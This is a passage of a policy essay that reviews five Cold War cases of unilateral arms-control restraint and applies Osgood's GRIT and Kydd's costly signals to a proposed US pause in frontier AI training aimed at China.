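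The pledge probably deserves only part of the credit. In the same speech Kennedy announced that talks in Moscow would begin shortly, so Khrushchev had agreed to negotiate before he heard the offer. But he did like the speech, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he praised it to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, the day after the two sides initialled the treaty.

Kennedy also gave up very little. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, and the United States could go on testing underground. It would have noticed a Soviet atmospheric test quickly, because fallout drifts across borders. Underground tests were still too hard to monitor, and disagreements about verification forced Kennedy to settle for a partial ban (National Security Archive, *The Test Ban Challenge*). The two countries moved their testing underground and continued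 for decades. Some of those explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders (National Security Archive, 2013), but the two governments did not make a public dispute of it.

### The biological weapons that Moscow kept

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence against them. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains why the decision was easy. Nixon's scientific advisers considered biological weapons slow, unreliable and unpredictable on the battlefield. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it kept its chemical weapons. Nixon also faced criticism at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

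To show that it was sincere, the United States began destroying its stocks in July 1971, in full view of the press, and later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted weapons facility. The diplomatic results were good. Moscow had insisted on one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, but now accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. The two governments presented identical drafts in August 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

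The Soviet Union signed the convention, which provided for no inspections, and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in breach of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the signing. Internal papers in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders were still debating how to cover up the programme in the last years of the Cold War.

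Of the five cases, this one best supports the critics. It is less clear that the Soviet Union built its weapons *because* the United States had stopped, as the narrow sense of exploitation used earlier requires. The head of a Russian research institute later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Soviet generals may have acted out of fear that the Americans were cheating, or they may equally have seen a chance to get ahead.

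The United States gave up biological weapons, which it considered nearly useless, and the Soviet Union never used its own against Americans. But for years Americans faced a danger their government knew little about. Bidgood and Revill credit the American decision with helping to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention. That seems fair, but the convention did not stop the Soviet programme.

### Gorbachev's nineteen months

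The Soviet Union again stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, under its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He renewed the halt several times and ended it only after an American test in February 1987. During those 19 months the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

Reagan's officials refused to join Gorbachev's halt to testing partly because they remembered Khrushchev's return to testing in 1961 and, as one of them recalled, were determined "never to be taken in again". They also thought the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the halt, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets "don't have any more to do". Gorbachev added to the suspicion by writing to Reagan privately on 28 July and going on television the next day. A year later FBIS (1986), the American agency that monitored foreign broadcasts, still thought he was speaking mainly to Reagan's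 critics in the West.

Besides distrusting the Soviet Union, the United States had its own reasons to test. It was developing new nuclear weapons and missile defences, and a White House spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* said that nuclear weapons remained an important part of American deterrence. Proof that Gorbachev was sincere would not have removed these reasons. Because the United States preferred testing to a joint halt, the two countries were not in an assurance game of the kind described earlier.

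The Soviet government came to regard its halt to nuclear testing as a burden. In an internal memorandum of 8 December 1986, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986) proposed resuming tests after the first American test of 1987. Ten days later Moscow said publicly that it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely" and that its security could suffer "grave damage", the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. There is little sign that the halt damaged Soviet security. The Soviet Union had nearly finished modernising its nuclear forces when the halt began, and it kept all of them. It lost ground relative to the United States, which continued testing at about its usual rate but did not speed up to exploit the halt.

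The halt may also have had some delayed benefits. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss limits on testing. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two treaties signed in the 1970s. The political scientist Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western distrust. This is hard to confirm, since Gorbachev made many other concessions in the same years.

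### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners held Gorbachev captive for three days in a failed coup, and American officials worried about who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He said he would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but asked it to take similar steps.

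Bush acted as if he had learned from 1985. Before he went on television, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person and Bush telephoned him. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with a similar list and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, announced further cuts in January 1992.

Conditions were unusually good. The two countries had just cooperated over the Gulf War and signed a treaty on long-range weapons, and both had finished building up their forces. Both also wanted to save money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Since each side kept its long-range missiles and submarines, neither had much to fear if the other cheated. This mattered because the two sides did not agree on any inspections, and there is still no treaty limiting these short-range weapons.

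Gorbachev's new halt to testing prompted members of the US Congress to propose a matching one, which became law in October 1992. Bidgood and Revill note that the United States has kept to it ever since. Gorbachev had wanted this response in 1985, but it came only seven years later, after the Cold War had ended.

### What the first movers lost

| Case | Who stopped first | What it kept | Did the rival match it? | Could the rival's cheating be seen? | What the first mover lost |
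|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, 1958–61 | Soviet Union, then both | Its arsenal | Yes, after seven months of further tests | Not small underground tests | Little, since it resumed before the joint halt. The United States lost some testing time when Moscow broke the joint halt. |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | United States | Its arsenal and underground tests | Yes, by treaty | Yes | Almost nothing |
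| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States | Nuclear and chemical weapons | On paper only | No | A weapon it valued little, while a secret threat grew |
| Tests, 1985–87 | Soviet Union | Its arsenal | No | Not relevant, since the United States tested openly | 19 months of testing |
| Short-range weapons, 1991 | United States | Long-range nuclear forces | Mostly | Only in part | Little, and it saved money |

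In three of the five cases, the rival broke a joint halt (1961), cheated on a treaty (after 1972) or declined to join a halt (1985). Critics are therefore right that a state that stops first cannot count on its rival to stop and stay stopped. There is much less support for their claim that the state that stops will suffer badly. Nobody attacked or coerced any of these states for stopping, though each had deliberately stopped something it could do without.

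### Small steps and costly signals

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a low-risk way to stop first, which he called *graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, or GRIT. A state announces a small step in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the rival to reply in kind. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed, and makes sure the rival can see it. It keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival doesn't, the state tries a few more small steps before giving up, and it can reverse any step the rival exploits.

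A better-known strategy, *tit-for-tat*, starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Tit-for-tat protects existing cooperation well, but two players who are already racing will keep racing for ever, because each copies the other. GRIT gives one of them a way to break the pattern, but it also lets a rival accept several concessions and return none. Gorbachev resumed testing only after the United States had carried out more than 20 tests during his moratorium, whereas under tit-for-tat he would have resumed after the first.

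Neither strategy explains why a rival should believe the first mover is sincere. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state can earn trust through *costly signals*, steps that a trustworthy state would take but an untrustworthy one would not, because faking them would mean giving up too much.

The RAND payoffs from earlier show how large a sacrifice such a signal requires. Suppose two governments are racing, and one can persuade the other to hold back by making a sacrifice. If the persuading government is trustworthy and puts the shared danger, *c*, at 2, it will then hold back too and get 7 instead of 5. If it is untrustworthy and puts *c* at 1, it will race alone and get 7.2 instead of 6. Persuading the rival is therefore worth 2 to a trustworthy government and 1.2 to an untrustworthy one.

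A sacrifice of 1.5 is worth making only for a trustworthy government, so the rival can believe it. The rival learns nothing from a sacrifice of 0.5, because either kind of government would make it. In this model the sacrifice has to be larger than *g*, the gain from racing (1.2 here), and smaller than the value of *c* to a trustworthy government. Osgood's small steps could add up to that much. If each is a sacrifice of 0.3, a rival that waits for five of them has seen a total of 1.5.

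Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* names Kennedy and Bush as presidents who used Osgood's approach. Kennedy's pledge fits the approach well because it was limited, public, and easy to check and reverse, and the treaty was a larger second step. Bush's withdrawals fit only in part. He didn't demand a reply, but he began with sweeping cuts instead of a small step. The cuts were closer to a costly signal, because a state cannot quickly rebuild weapons it has destroyed, although the money he saved made the signal less costly.

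Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice to persist, but his halt to nuclear testing did not at first meet Kydd's standard for a credible signal. If the Soviet Union had no more tests to do, it gave up nothing by stopping. It gave up more each time he renewed the halt, which may be why some Western observers slowly began to believe him. Nixon's renunciation was also a weak signal, because any government might give up a weapon it thought useless. The 1958 moratorium worked more like tit-for-tat, since each side promised to refrain only while the other did, and the Americans resumed testing two weeks after the Soviets did.

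Osgood wanted steps that a state could take back, so that it would be safe if its rival did not respond, while Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that are hard to reverse, so that the rival will believe them. A halt to frontier training partly satisfies both, because a government can end it at any time but cannot recover the training time it has already given up.

### Why the record may be a poor guide to AI

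Even if the five cases were a random sample, finding no disaster among them would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with disaster in as many as 45 per cent of such halts. They are also far from random. Bidgood and Revill picked three well-known initiatives and warn that their findings may not generalise, and McDonnell chose his cases to include both successes and failures. Other unilateral steps have lapsed. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich describes Russia's declared moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which ended because it drew no matching response, though he thinks it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

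More importantly, governments stop first when they think it is safe. A government that expects a rival to exploit its restraint usually carries on, so the record may leave out the cases in which restraint would have done the most harm. The United States, for example, considered holding back on the hydrogen bomb but went ahead. No state in these five cases gave up something it believed would decide its survival. Someone who believes that a lead in AI would be decisive can therefore learn little from them.

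The first movers also kept enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States would still have such weapons during a halt to frontier training, which makes the comparison closer than it may seem. The comparison would fail if AI made those weapons useless.

Stopping was also much cheaper than it would be in AI. Nuclear tests and anthrax earned no revenue, and in 1991 both governments saved money. A halt to frontier training would cost large companies revenue, though that loss would make the halt more convincing to a rival.

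AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union could go 19 months without testing, to little effect, because its bombs already worked. By the AI Security Institute's measure, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in 19 months, so a government that paused AI training and waited that long for a reply, as Gorbachev did with testing, would be taking a far bigger risk than he took.

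The other large difference is how easily other countries can detect a programme. A big nuclear explosion shakes the ground or spreads fallout, so it can be detected from a distance. Germ weapons could be made in laboratories that looked like ordinary medical ones. Frontier training falls somewhere between, since large data centres are easier to see than the work inside them. The secret Soviet programme shows the danger of relying on a signed treaty when nobody can inspect.

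### A first step in frontier training

To try Osgood's method with China, the United States could require its developers to cut the computing power they use for frontier training by a tenth for six months, while existing models stayed in use. It would give Beijing a few weeks' private notice, more than Bush gave Moscow in 1991, and then announce the start date, the end date and the response it hoped for. It could let outside observers measure the cut at a few large data centres. The cut would have to come in the middle of planned training runs, because Chinese officials would discount one that began just after American companies had finished their latest models, as Reagan discounted Gorbachev's halt.

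The risk would be small. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a small cut would cost little of the lead over China:

| Cut in American computing power | Lead eventually lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 1.0 month |
| 30% | 1.7 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months |

These figures assume that Chinese developers keep gaining as much from copying American models as they do now. They also apply to lasting cuts, so a cut of a tenth for only six months should mean a loss of at most about two weeks.

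China could reply with a different measure. Bidgood and Revill point out that separate unilateral steps let states with different forces choose measures that suit them. China has far less computing power, so it might prefer to suspend one large training run already under way, or to declare its biggest data centres and admit observers to some of them. The reply should count only if it requires China to give something up and outsiders can check it. A speech welcoming the American cut would not be enough, nor would a pause at a laboratory that had just released a model.

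Invented probabilities can illustrate how much such a reply should change American minds. Suppose officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that China would keep a joint halt. If it would, they expect an 80 per cent chance that it matches the first step. If it plans to race, they still expect a 40 per cent chance, because matching gives up little. If China matches, their confidence that it would keep a halt should rise to 57 per cent. This is just short of the 60 per cent needed for a full halt in the earlier assurance game, but it could justify a second step, perhaps a cut of a fifth. If China matched that step too, with the same odds, their confidence should rise to 73 per cent.

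China's reply would be stronger evidence if a state that planned to race would rarely give it. If a China that planned to race would match only 20 per cent of the time, one match would be enough to make the United States 73 per cent confident that China was not planning to race. Washington should therefore ask for something that a racing state would be very reluctant to give, such as access for inspectors to a major data centre, even if China is more likely to refuse.

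If China did nothing, American confidence should fall to 18 per cent in the first example, and a larger cut would be a mistake. Osgood would still advise the United States to complete the six months it had promised and then try another small step of a different kind, since Beijing might need time to overcome its suspicions. To limit the risk, Washington could decide in advance how much of its lead it was willing to lose. With a limit of one month, it could make a 10 per cent cut twice and then return to full speed with most of its lead intact.
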